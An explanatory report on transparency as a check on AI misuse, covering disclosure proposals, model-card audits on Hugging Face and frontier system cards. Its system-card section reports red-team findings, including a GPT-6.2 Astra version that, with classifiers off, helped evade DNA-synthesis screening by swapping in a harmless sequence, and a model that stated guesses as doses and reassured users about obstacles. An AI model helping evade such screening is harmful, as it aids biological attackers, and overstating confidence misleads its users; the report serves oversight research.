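# Transparency in AI Development as a Safeguard Against Misuse

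## What developers are asked to disclose, and how that could limit misuse

Transparency in AI development means that a developer discloses how it built, tested and protected an AI system, or how people use it. The developer may disclose this to everyone or only to a restricted audience, such as a regulator. Campaigners and lawmakers want disclosure for many reasons, including to protect copyright and privacy and to limit misuse. If people outside the company know what a system can do and where it fails, more of them can guard against misuse, and fewer may use the system to harm others. Some disclosure is voluntary, but California and the European Union, among others, now require some of it by law.

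### Two kinds of misuse

Malicious use means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. Scammers, for example, clone a person's voice and telephone a victim. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a loved one. Misapplication means using a system for a task it does not suit, without intending harm. Suppose a clinic buys a model that its developer trained on X-rays of adults. If a doctor uses it on a child, the child may get a wrong diagnosis.

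Disclosure alone can prevent a clinic from mistakenly using an X-ray tool on children, because a doctor who reads that the training data included no children's X-rays has a reason to stop. A notice that a voice tool is not for impersonation will not deter a fraudster, who already knows this and does not care. Disclosure can help stop him only if it leads someone else to act, such as the toolmaker, who might add a filter, or a bank, which might stop accepting a voice as proof of identity.

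The *International AI Safety Report* uses "misuse" only for deliberate harm, while the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, writes of both intended and unintended misuse. The wider sense is more useful for judging disclosure, because the same document can reach both a doctor who might misuse a system by accident and a fraudster who would do so on purpose.

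### What developers disclose, and to whom

Proposals for disclosure tend to cover training data, capabilities, test results, safeguards, usage and incidents. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), written as a menu of options for companies before that year's AI Safety Summit, is a fairly full example. It suggests that developers report test results along with how long the testing took, how independent the testers were and what access they had. It also suggests that they report the model's risks before and after adding safeguards. Incident reports would cover what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and how the company could have prevented it. Developers would give governments some of this information before training starts, including a forecast of the dangerous capabilities they expect.

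The officials would give governments the complete disclosures and the public a less detailed version. For instance, a company might publish the summary result of a test for dangerous capabilities but withhold the technique used to elicit them. Customers would learn which uses break the terms of service. Independent testers would get, case by case, much of what governments get, and rival developers would get general lessons.

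Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, put more emphasis on disclosure to the public. They argue that citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms, and that governments have few staff to look for them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published plans for managing severe risks and found that only three of the companies had committed to disclosing their risk assessments publicly on a continuing basis. Reports timed to a public release will also miss models that a company uses only in-house. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what developers could report about these models, to whom and how often.

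### Claims that outsiders can check

A company's disclosures can be wrong or dishonest, so *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposes that AI developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that others can test against evidence. Its proposals grew out of a 2019 workshop, and its contributors came from OpenAI, Google and many universities and institutes. By then, more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders could rarely tell whether any of them kept to those principles. The paper draws a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the norms, laws and institutions behind an aircraft rather than the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

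Brundage and colleagues made ten recommendations. Three concern software, such as keeping audit trails, and three concern hardware, such as measuring precisely how much computing power a project uses. The other four concern institutions and bear most directly on misuse. The researchers wanted developers to practise red-teaming, in which testers think like attackers and try to make a system do what it should not. They also wanted bounties for outsiders who report flaws, because outsiders had little incentive to look for flaws and no formal way to report them.

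Developers have good reasons to withhold trade secrets, personal data and details that could help someone misuse a system, but they can also use those reasons as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. The case for independent auditing is that an auditor with privileged access can check a developer's claims without publishing the confidential information behind them.

The remaining institutional proposal is incident sharing. A company that admits a failure is embarrassed by it, even though everyone else can learn from the report, so Brundage and colleagues suggested that a trusted third party collect the reports and remove the names. They did not think verification would be enough, because some important claims cannot be verified and governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

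### Routes from disclosure to less misuse

The simplest way disclosure can limit misuse is by teaching users a model's limits so that they stay within them. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats for documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of how such documents work in practice. Under the theory it describes, good documentation lets a team spot a mismatch between a model's training data and the setting where they plan to use it. This depends on somebody reading the documentation. Many practitioners skim it and then arrange a meeting with the people who built the system, which is difficult or impossible when another company built it.

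Writing the document may also help, because developers who have to describe foreseeable harms must think about them, perhaps early enough to change the design. The evidence for this is thin, and some of it concerns people who read documentation rather than those who write it. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns unprompted. Those without it often raised similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to say what they would do about them. Companies also reward documentation work poorly, and staff under time pressure copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions blank.

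Outsiders can find flaws that the developer then fixes. Bommasani and colleagues observe that thousands of people are willing to test prominent models, far more than any company employs to do so, and they have no commercial tie to the result. A jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, often works on other companies' models too, so one report could lead to several repairs if someone passed it on. A repair hinders malicious users whether or not they have read anything the developer disclosed, but it happens only if the developer acts on the report.

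Customers, journalists and courts can also put pressure on a company whose disclosures look bad. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a developer with weak safety measures attracts unwelcome attention. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*. They compared rules on training data with American nutrition labels, the model for many AI proposals. In random samples in 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency secured two court injunctions for misleading labels. When checks are that weak, outsiders have little reliable information they can use to put pressure on a company.

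Shen and colleagues argue that even an accurate label changes nothing unless its readers understand it and have something better to switch to, and unless their switching gives the company a reason to improve. Companies can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose. When American food producers had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more of them reported it as an ingredient, because over-reporting was less likely to bring a penalty. Companies also have a reason to stay vague, since honest disclosure may give evidence to people who want to sue. In cases of malicious use, the person who loses money to a cloned voice was probably never the toolmaker's customer and cannot punish it by buying elsewhere, so pressure on the company has to come mainly from journalists and courts.

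The last way disclosure can limit misuse is by helping banks, police forces, security teams and rival AI companies learn how an attack works and prepare for the next one. Amazon's safety framework, for example, commits the company to sharing threat patterns with other developers and government agencies. Aviation has long had a similar exchange in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the aviation regulator. Of all the ways disclosure can limit misuse, this one targets malicious use most directly, and it does not depend on the public reading what is disclosed.

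### How disclosure can help attackers

Attackers can also read what developers disclose. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more from a publication. Attackers gain little if they would have discovered the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill to apply it. Those who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders' gain depends on whether a remedy exists and how easily it spreads.

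Vendors can usually fix an ordinary software flaw within weeks by releasing a patch that installs automatically over the internet. Much AI misuse instead exploits social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited the way people recognise each other by voice, which no patch can fix. Publishing a tool that detects fakes does not solve the problem, because attackers can train their own systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, and their conclusion concerns papers, code and trained models, which give an attacker much more than a table of test scores does.

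Bommasani and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from computer security, that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI. They would publish general information about risks freely but withhold specific vulnerabilities until those who can fix them have had notice. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because only some AI risks resemble software flaws. A jailbreak does if the model runs on its developer's own servers, since the developer can fix it for every user at once. A method for cloning voices can't be fixed this way, and neither can a flaw in an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, because the developer cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

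### The main practices

Most of the practices in use or under discussion aim to reduce misuse mainly in one way, and releasing models openly can also help attackers.

| Practice | What it discloses | Main audience | Route to less misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | A model's intended uses, test results and limits | Users, other developers | Users learn limits; writers notice risks |
| System card | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and test results of a major model | Public, researchers | Outsiders find flaws; pressure |
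| Training-data summary | Sources and types of data | Public, courts | Pressure |
| Transparency index | How much each company discloses | Press, customers, lawmakers | Pressure |
| Audit or outside testing | The model itself, sometimes internal records | Vetted testers | Outsiders find flaws |
| Bounty | Flaws that outsiders report | The developer, later others | Outsiders find flaws |
| Abuse report | Malicious use the developer has caught | Public, other companies, police | Defenders learn about attacks |
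| Incident report | Serious harm or a near miss | Government, sometimes the public | Defenders learn about attacks; pressure |
| Open release | The trained model | Anyone, attackers included | Outsiders find flaws |
| Disclosure law | Whatever the legislature requires | Public, regulators | Pressure, backed by penalties |

### Why the effects are hard to measure

To show that a disclosure reduced misuse, a researcher would need reliable counts of misuse before and after it, and a comparison, such as similar models whose developers disclosed nothing new over the same months. Such counts barely exist. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that victims of AI-enabled fraud often keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of further harm. Most of the evidence comes from databases of individual cases. One of these, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, shows a steep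 rise since 2021 in reported incidents involving AI-generated content, which could mean more abuse, more reporting or both. Misapplication is probably even harder to count, because the clinic may never find out that its diagnosis was wrong.

It is also hard to establish whether disclosure causes a fall in misuse. Strong evidence shows that criminals and state-backed hackers use AI in cyberattacks, yet the *International AI Safety Report* leaves open whether AI has made attacks more numerous or more severe overall. If researchers cannot isolate the effect of AI itself, they will have more trouble isolating the effect of a document about it. A developer may also publish a safety report on the day it releases a model with tighter filters and new account rules, and a later fall in misuse would not show which change caused it.

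Bommasani and colleagues accept that transparency's effects are "diffuse and indirect", and research on documentation supports this. Only eight of the 37 documentation formats in Winecoff and Bogen's review came with any empirical evidence. For most of the rest, someone had filled in the template for a real or imagined system, which shows little more than that it can be completed. Winecoff and Bogen found limited direct evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI, which is itself several steps removed from reducing misuse.

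Researchers can still check individual steps between disclosure and reduced misuse, such as whether a user dropped a plan after reading about a model's limits, or whether a developer repaired a flaw that a tester reported. For misapplication, evidence of one such step may be most of what is needed to show that disclosure helped. Malicious users, however, can switch to a tool with weaker safeguards, so repairing a flaw reduces misuse only if they do not switch.

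## Model cards on Hugging Face

Model cards are short documents that state a model's intended uses, test results and limits. They have become the standard way to document a model, and they are the clearest attempt to reduce misuse by teaching users about a model's limits. Researchers can study cards in bulk because of Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download. Every model's page has space for a card, and developers have filled in tens of thousands of them, with varying care.

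### The original proposal

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019), written almost entirely by Google researchers, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each model. Mitchell and colleagues had noticed that people tended to discover a model's systematic errors only after it was in use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, and she later helped to show that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards partly to reduce the use of models "in contexts for which they are not well suited", so their stated aim was to prevent misapplication rather than malicious use.

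They suggested nine sections:

1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type and licence.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope.
3. Factors: the groups of people, equipment and surroundings that may change how well the model works.
4. Metrics: the measures of performance, and why the developer chose them.
5. Evaluation data: the data on which the developer tested the model.
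6. Training data: the same details for the data the model learned from, or a bare outline if that data is confidential.
7. Quantitative analyses: test results for each group or condition, and for combinations such as older women.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, possible harms and especially risky uses.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as groups missing from the test data.

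The out-of-scope entry does the most to prevent misapplication. Mitchell and colleagues modelled it on the warning labels on food and toys and wanted it to cover the mistakes a reasonable user might make. One of their examples is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). Another is a note that a classifier works only on black-and-white images, with a pointer to the same group's classifier for colour images. This gives readers a better option, which Shen and colleagues consider necessary for a label to change anything.

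Mitchell and colleagues also wrote two sample cards. One describes a toxicity detector that the Google affiliate Jigsaw built in 2017. The detector estimates how likely people are to see an online comment as toxic, meaning so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it might drive them out of a discussion. The card lists helping human moderators and giving feedback to commenters as intended uses. It rules out fully automated moderation and judgments about particular individuals.

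To test the toxicity detector, researchers took template sentences, some toxic and some not, and inserted words for different groups of people. The first version performed poorly on sentences containing "lesbian", "gay" or "homosexual", while the fifth did about as well on those as on the rest. A forum that let the first version delete comments unsupervised could have removed harmless ones about gay people. Its owner could have learned this beforehand from a model card, but there was none at the time, and some users found the problem themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that teams who write a card for every launch may catch such biases earlier.

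"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (Mitchell et al., 2019) says that a card's quality depends on the integrity of the person who writes it. It also says that cards are unlikely, in the near term, to be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, deliberate or not. The paper presents cards as one tool among several, alongside outside audits and red-teaming.

### What developers write in their cards

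In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

Many model cards on Hugging Face contain little about the model's limits. Liang and colleagues used keywords to identify each card's sections. They found that 74.3% of cards described the training but only 17.4% described limitations, and the share describing limitations was falling by about 0.3 percentage points a week after they adjusted for model type. Of the "uses" sections that developers had completed, 8.1% mentioned misapplications, a term the researchers use for both malicious use and honest but unsuitable uses, such as high-stakes decisions. The 100 most downloaded models had better cards. Of these, 39% had a limitations section, and 44.6% of the completed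 uses sections mentioned misapplications.

Even when a model card includes a section, it may be of little help. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 model documents from Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub and companies' own websites, and checked each against 22 yes-or-no questions. Only 32% gave any situation in which a user should not use the model. One of the best was Nvidia's card for a system that detects people, bags and faces in images. It states that the system may fail when an object is smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, when more than 20% of it is hidden, or when the light is poor. Someone planning to install the system in a dim car park would know to test it first. A more typical card described its model as a Dutch language model but did not state whether it could handle, for example, social media posts.

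Bhat and colleagues also found that documents on Hugging Face covered about as much, on average, as GitHub documents whose authors never mentioned model cards. Hugging Face labels a model's main text file its "model card" but did not check what developers put in it.

Several later audits have looked for content about limits and risks. *Responsible AI in Open Ecosystems* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2024) covered every openly accessible model on Hugging Face that was complete enough to use. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 cards for models of many types and sizes. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) reports what software could extract about nearly 98,000 models to build a machine-readable inventory of each. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword check of 18 popular cards.

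| Audit | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | 17.4% had a limitations section |
| Bhat and colleagues | 132 documents, 2022 | 32% gave uses to avoid |
| Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models, 2024 | 2.2% had documentation of risks |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | About 97,940 models, 2026 | 16.7% had technical limitations, 9.8% a safety risk assessment |
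| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards, 2026 | 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse |

These figures do not form a trend, because the researchers sampled different models and counted different things. Popular models tend to have fuller cards, so a typical user probably sees a better card than the average one on the site. Software also misses much of what the cards contain. The inventory tool found no "intended use" information for any of its nearly 98,000 models, which must be wrong, because people who read the cards often find it. One likely reason is that developers do not agree on headings. Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different section names.

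*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 498 of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had a card by January 2026, though the quality was very uneven. For popular models, the important question is now what the card contains.

Counting the model cards that have a risk section can badly overstate how many contain useful information about risk. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) covers 64,116 cards with such a section, dating from up to 2024. About 85% contained no real information about risk, nearly always because the developer had left the default template unchanged. In an earlier collection, which ran up to 2022, the figure was 8%. The number of cards with information about risk more than doubled between the two collections, from about 4,200 to about 9,700, but the number of empty sections grew far faster.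 Some of the completed sections were hardly more useful, with warnings such as that the model "makes mistakes".

Some developers address malicious use in their model cards. The card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator that anyone can download, has sections on misuse and out-of-scope use. These may help an honest user who is unsure what is acceptable, but someone who wants to make abusive images can ignore them.

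### Why developers leave out the limits

Developers often do not know who will read their documentation. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine IBM developers to fill in a FactSheet, the company's format for documenting AI. The sample they gave the developers had 39 questions, including one on how someone could abuse the system and one on situations it did not suit. The developers found it hard to guess what readers would need, and those who knew a model well left out things a newcomer would want to know. Most assumed bias would not be an issue, even when the researchers' follow-up questions suggested it might be.

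Hind and colleagues wondered how anyone without long experience in a field could foresee how people in it would use or misuse a model. Developers had less trouble when they knew their readers, as with a salary recommendation model that the same group of managers reviewed each year. A developer who uploads a general-purpose model to Hugging Face has no such group in mind.

Competition may also discourage developers from disclosing risks. Chakraborti and colleagues looked at 789 projects on a popular Hugging Face leaderboard, which ranked language models by their test scores, and found that the higher-scoring models were less likely to have risk documentation. Testing itself does not seem to be the cause, since in a separate analysis of 7,903 projects, developers who reported test results were much more likely to document risks. Some developers seeking a high rank may see little to gain from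 listing their model's faults, though the figures show only a correlation.

To prompt developers while they worked, Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write code. It displays the sections of a model card beside the code, with a short explanation of each, and alerts users to any empty sections when they export the card. In a lab study, 16 people each received a poor model card and had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks, which involved choosing or building a model and improving the card. Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of data on race, while none of the eight without it did.

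DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The researchers had planted three errors in the card, and nobody in either group fixed all of them. People with DocML fixed nine errors and people without it fixed ten. Bhat and colleagues accept that a lab is a poor place to test a nudge, because they had just told everyone about model cards. In ordinary work, a nudge might matter more, because people would not have just been told about model cards, or it might matter less once they got used to dismissing it.

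### What people do with the documents

Liang and colleagues tested whether a good card changes how many people download a model. They chose 42 fairly popular models that had no card, or one of 100 words or fewer. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each model. Each card took about 40 minutes to write, and the cards averaged roughly 600 words. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 the week after. They compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

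A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because downloads might have risen or fallen across the whole site in those weeks. The researchers therefore picked 92 similar models as controls, left their cards alone, and used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured the change in the models with new cards, measured the change in the controls, and subtracted the second from the first. Written as an equation, it looks like this:

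Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own weekly average before the trial, which keeps very popular models from dominating the results. T is 1 for models that received a card and 0 for controls. P is 1 for the weeks after the upload and 0 for the weeks before. β₂ is the change in the controls, and β₃ is the additional change in the models that received cards. β₃ measures the effect of the cards only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without them.

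In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and by 2.4% for controls, an estimated effect of −0.2 percentage points. In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% for models with new cards (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the controls showed no significant change. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, because fewer people were choosing models that week. But the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving, so the holiday does not explain why the batches differed. The trial is weak evidence that cards attract users, since the batch that showed an effect had 16 models and the batch that showed none had 26.

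Even a clear result would not have shown whether cards reduce misuse, because the trial measured downloads. The audits of card content did not measure misuse either. An effective warning should sometimes reduce downloads. If a children's clinic reads that an X-ray tool is only for adults and looks elsewhere, the card has prevented a misapplication and lowered the download count. A longer, more professional-looking card might also attract people whose purpose the model does not suit. To distinguish these effects, researchers would have to follow what people did with a model after downloading it. Liang and colleagues called for larger randomised studies that would look beyond downloads to how people use models and the consequences.

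A datasheet is a related document that describes a dataset as a model card describes a model. It covers when, where and how the data was gathered, its recommended uses and, for data about people, who they are and whether they consented. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers, several of them students, to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a project for a chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras and, later, to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Boyd gave everyone a sample of 171 photographs in which most of the faces were white and male. She also gave 11 of the engineers, chosen at random, a datasheet which noted that imbalance and that the people pictured had not necessarily agreed to this use.

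Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. One engineer read the whole document in order and joked about not caring about various entries before reaching a question about whether anybody had analysed the impact on the people in the photographs. Nobody had, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

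The groups were small, and a gap at least this large in favour of the datasheet would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Eight engineers without a datasheet said nothing about a problem while working, but all eight named one in the interview afterwards. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were already on many people's minds. She wrote the datasheet herself and made sure it mentioned the imbalance. If real datasheets resemble the model cards on Hugging Face, many would leave it out.

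Engineers who noticed a problem did not always think of a good remedy. Two considered darkening the skin in photographs of white people, and one of them then decided it was probably a bad idea because facial features differ too. At least four others wanted to collect more photographs. Four engineers, all of whom had a datasheet, considered replacing the dataset altogether. People who write such documents hope that readers will learn of a limit and drop an unsuitable plan. These four came close to doing that, although they had nothing to lose by it in an exercise.

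## Safety reports published with leading models

Most people use the leading models through a service such as ChatGPT or Claude, where the company also filters conversations, watches for abuse and can ban accounts. A model card covers only one part of that service, so companies publish a longer safety report with most major models. Many call this report a system card. It describes dangerous capabilities, safeguards and test results, and it discusses malicious use at length, which few model cards on Hugging Face do.

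### How system cards grew out of model cards

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the idea. Meta argued that risk comes from the whole product, including its data and the software around the model, so documenting the model alone leaves too much out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, who work at the software company Red Hat, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without wheels and steering. For example, a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud is part of the software around the model, and a model card might not mention it.

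A safety document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Most of the 22 system cards Meta has published explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram choose what to show them, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a much more technical report. Google mostly calls its documents model cards, and Microsoft publishes "transparency notes".

System cards have also become much longer. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards to be one or two pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is 319 pages long, as the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) noted. A doctor deciding whether to use a model will not read that much. Researchers, journalists, competitors and a few bloggers do, and a system card can limit misuse mainly through them.

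Companies now also measure each model against their own safety policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework define levels of dangerous capability that require stronger safeguards. In a new model's system card, the company says which levels it believes the model has reached and gives its reasons.

### The biology tests in one system card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one model released under two names with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations can use Mythos, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which announced the next version in November, describes the same arrangement.

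Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

A model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is, so Anthropic ran several tests on an earlier "helpful-only" version with the safeguards against harmful requests removed. For each of the three automated tests relevant to CB-1, Anthropic published the score at which it would start to worry.

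| Test | Score that Anthropic considers notable | Result for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks on planning how to obtain a dangerous virus or other pathogen | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test: difficult questions that include images | 0.221, the average score of human experts | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA fragments that slip past the checks of companies that make DNA to order | Meets all five criteria for all ten pathogens by at least one method | Met all five for one pathogen |

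Mythos 5.1 scored above the mark on the planning tasks, in one case by only 0.01, and scored more than twice the experts' average on the virology questions. It scored well below the mark on evading DNA checks. Anthropic has doubts about that test and plans to stop reporting it, because the automatic grader can pass a design that would not produce a working virus and reject an approach that might.

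Specialists in biological and chemical defence also tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help. They rated that help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated its help 0. Nobody gave a 4, though the experts judged the resulting plans largely feasible.

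Another exercise is directly relevant to CB-2 because it compared specialists with generalists. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure.

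Anthropic nevertheless concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2. It rarely produced new ideas, its strategic judgment was poor, and its mistakes took considerable expertise to catch. On CB-1, the opening summary states that the model has the capability, while the biology chapter concludes only that it may. The difference has no practical effect, because Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold either way.

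The safeguards for CB-1 include classifiers, programs that scan conversations as they happen and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also controls who can get an exemption, pays people who report ways around the safeguards, prepares quick responses to new jailbreaks and protects the model against theft. Although it rated the model below CB-2, it kept the additional limits it had placed on Mythos 5 for biology research that could serve either medicine or weapons. It judges the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

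Nearly all of this concerns malicious use, but the testers' complaints would also be useful to an honest biologist. The model presented guesses as doses, made errors of a factor of ten or more, and reassured users about practical obstacles until someone challenged it. People who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors. This warning could prevent a misapplication in an ordinary laboratory, but it appears on page 21 of a document with more than 200 pages, and people there may not read that far.

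### What readers can check and what they must trust

Readers can check whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from its published results. They can see that 0.81 is above 0.80, or that the exercise with generalists points towards CB-2 more than the experts' ratings do. The CB-2 decision depends much more on judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviewed the card for the next version and agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's mind. The card gave many figures, including graders' estimate that reproducing participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the less capable Claude Opus 5.5. But readers could not tell whether 30 days would have met the threshold.

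Anthropic can also discount a result after seeing it. In a test of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to distinguish between strong models and because its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic must have known before running the test that the targets were simulated.

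Readers mostly have to take the scores on trust. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house, some on a version of the model that the public cannot use. It reports experts' ratings of attack plans but sensibly leaves out the plans. Anthropic's companion *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the company's models together, is public only in redacted form.

Keeping test data secret can also make a test better. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI asked its model to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet shared publicly, so the model could not have memorised the answers from published papers. Without access to those results, outsiders cannot repeat the test.

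When several organisations use the same test, readers can roughly compare their models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, close to the 58% that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. Small gaps mean little, however. When Anthropic updated its version of the test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order.

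SecureBio, which studies biological risks, also found a flaw in the model's safeguards. OpenAI relies on both trained refusals and separate classifiers. In late October 2026, it gave SecureBio early access to several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, including one with the biology classifiers switched off. When asked to help evade DNA checks, that version refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas earlier models had refused every request with their classifiers off. It sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, using a method that an attacker could have applied to the dangerous sequence.

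SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so ordinary users probably could not have exploited the gap without also getting past the classifiers. The episode is good evidence that outside testing can lead to a repair, but weaker evidence for publishing the results, because SecureBio reported the problem privately before the launch on 17 November and published its account on 2 December.

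### Late, missing and uneven reports

Google and OpenAI had promised the Biden White House that they would publish safety reports for all significant new public models. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety results. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that the promise arguably set no deadline, so Google may not have broken it. But for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had tested the model or whether the model had dangerous capabilities. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same year without a system card. It said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate card because it was not a frontier model.

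Delays in publishing a safety report matter most when other people have to prepare for what a model can do. If a company learns that its model can explain new routes to a biological weapon, DNA suppliers and health officials need time to respond. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Transformer that companies should disclose such capabilities soon after noticing them. Even a report published on launch day may be too late by that standard.

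Chinese companies publish much less. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises the findings, which Reuters had reported that October:

| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share of all 857 |
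|---|---|---|
| A published test result for that specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

These figures count only published reports, and the companies could have tested their models privately. They also cover nearly six years of releases, many from before system cards were common anywhere. American companies also release some models without a report, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, so measuring the gap would require the same count for them. Even so, outsiders had no published test results to examine for more than 96% of the Chinese releases.

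Ratings are hard to compare even between companies that publish detailed cards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. "High" and "CB-1" come from different policies with different definitions, so a customer cannot use them to decide which company's model is riskier. The layout also varies. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for tests for a High rating, tests for a Critical rating and tests that are only informative, which makes it easier to see which results were meant to count toward a rating.

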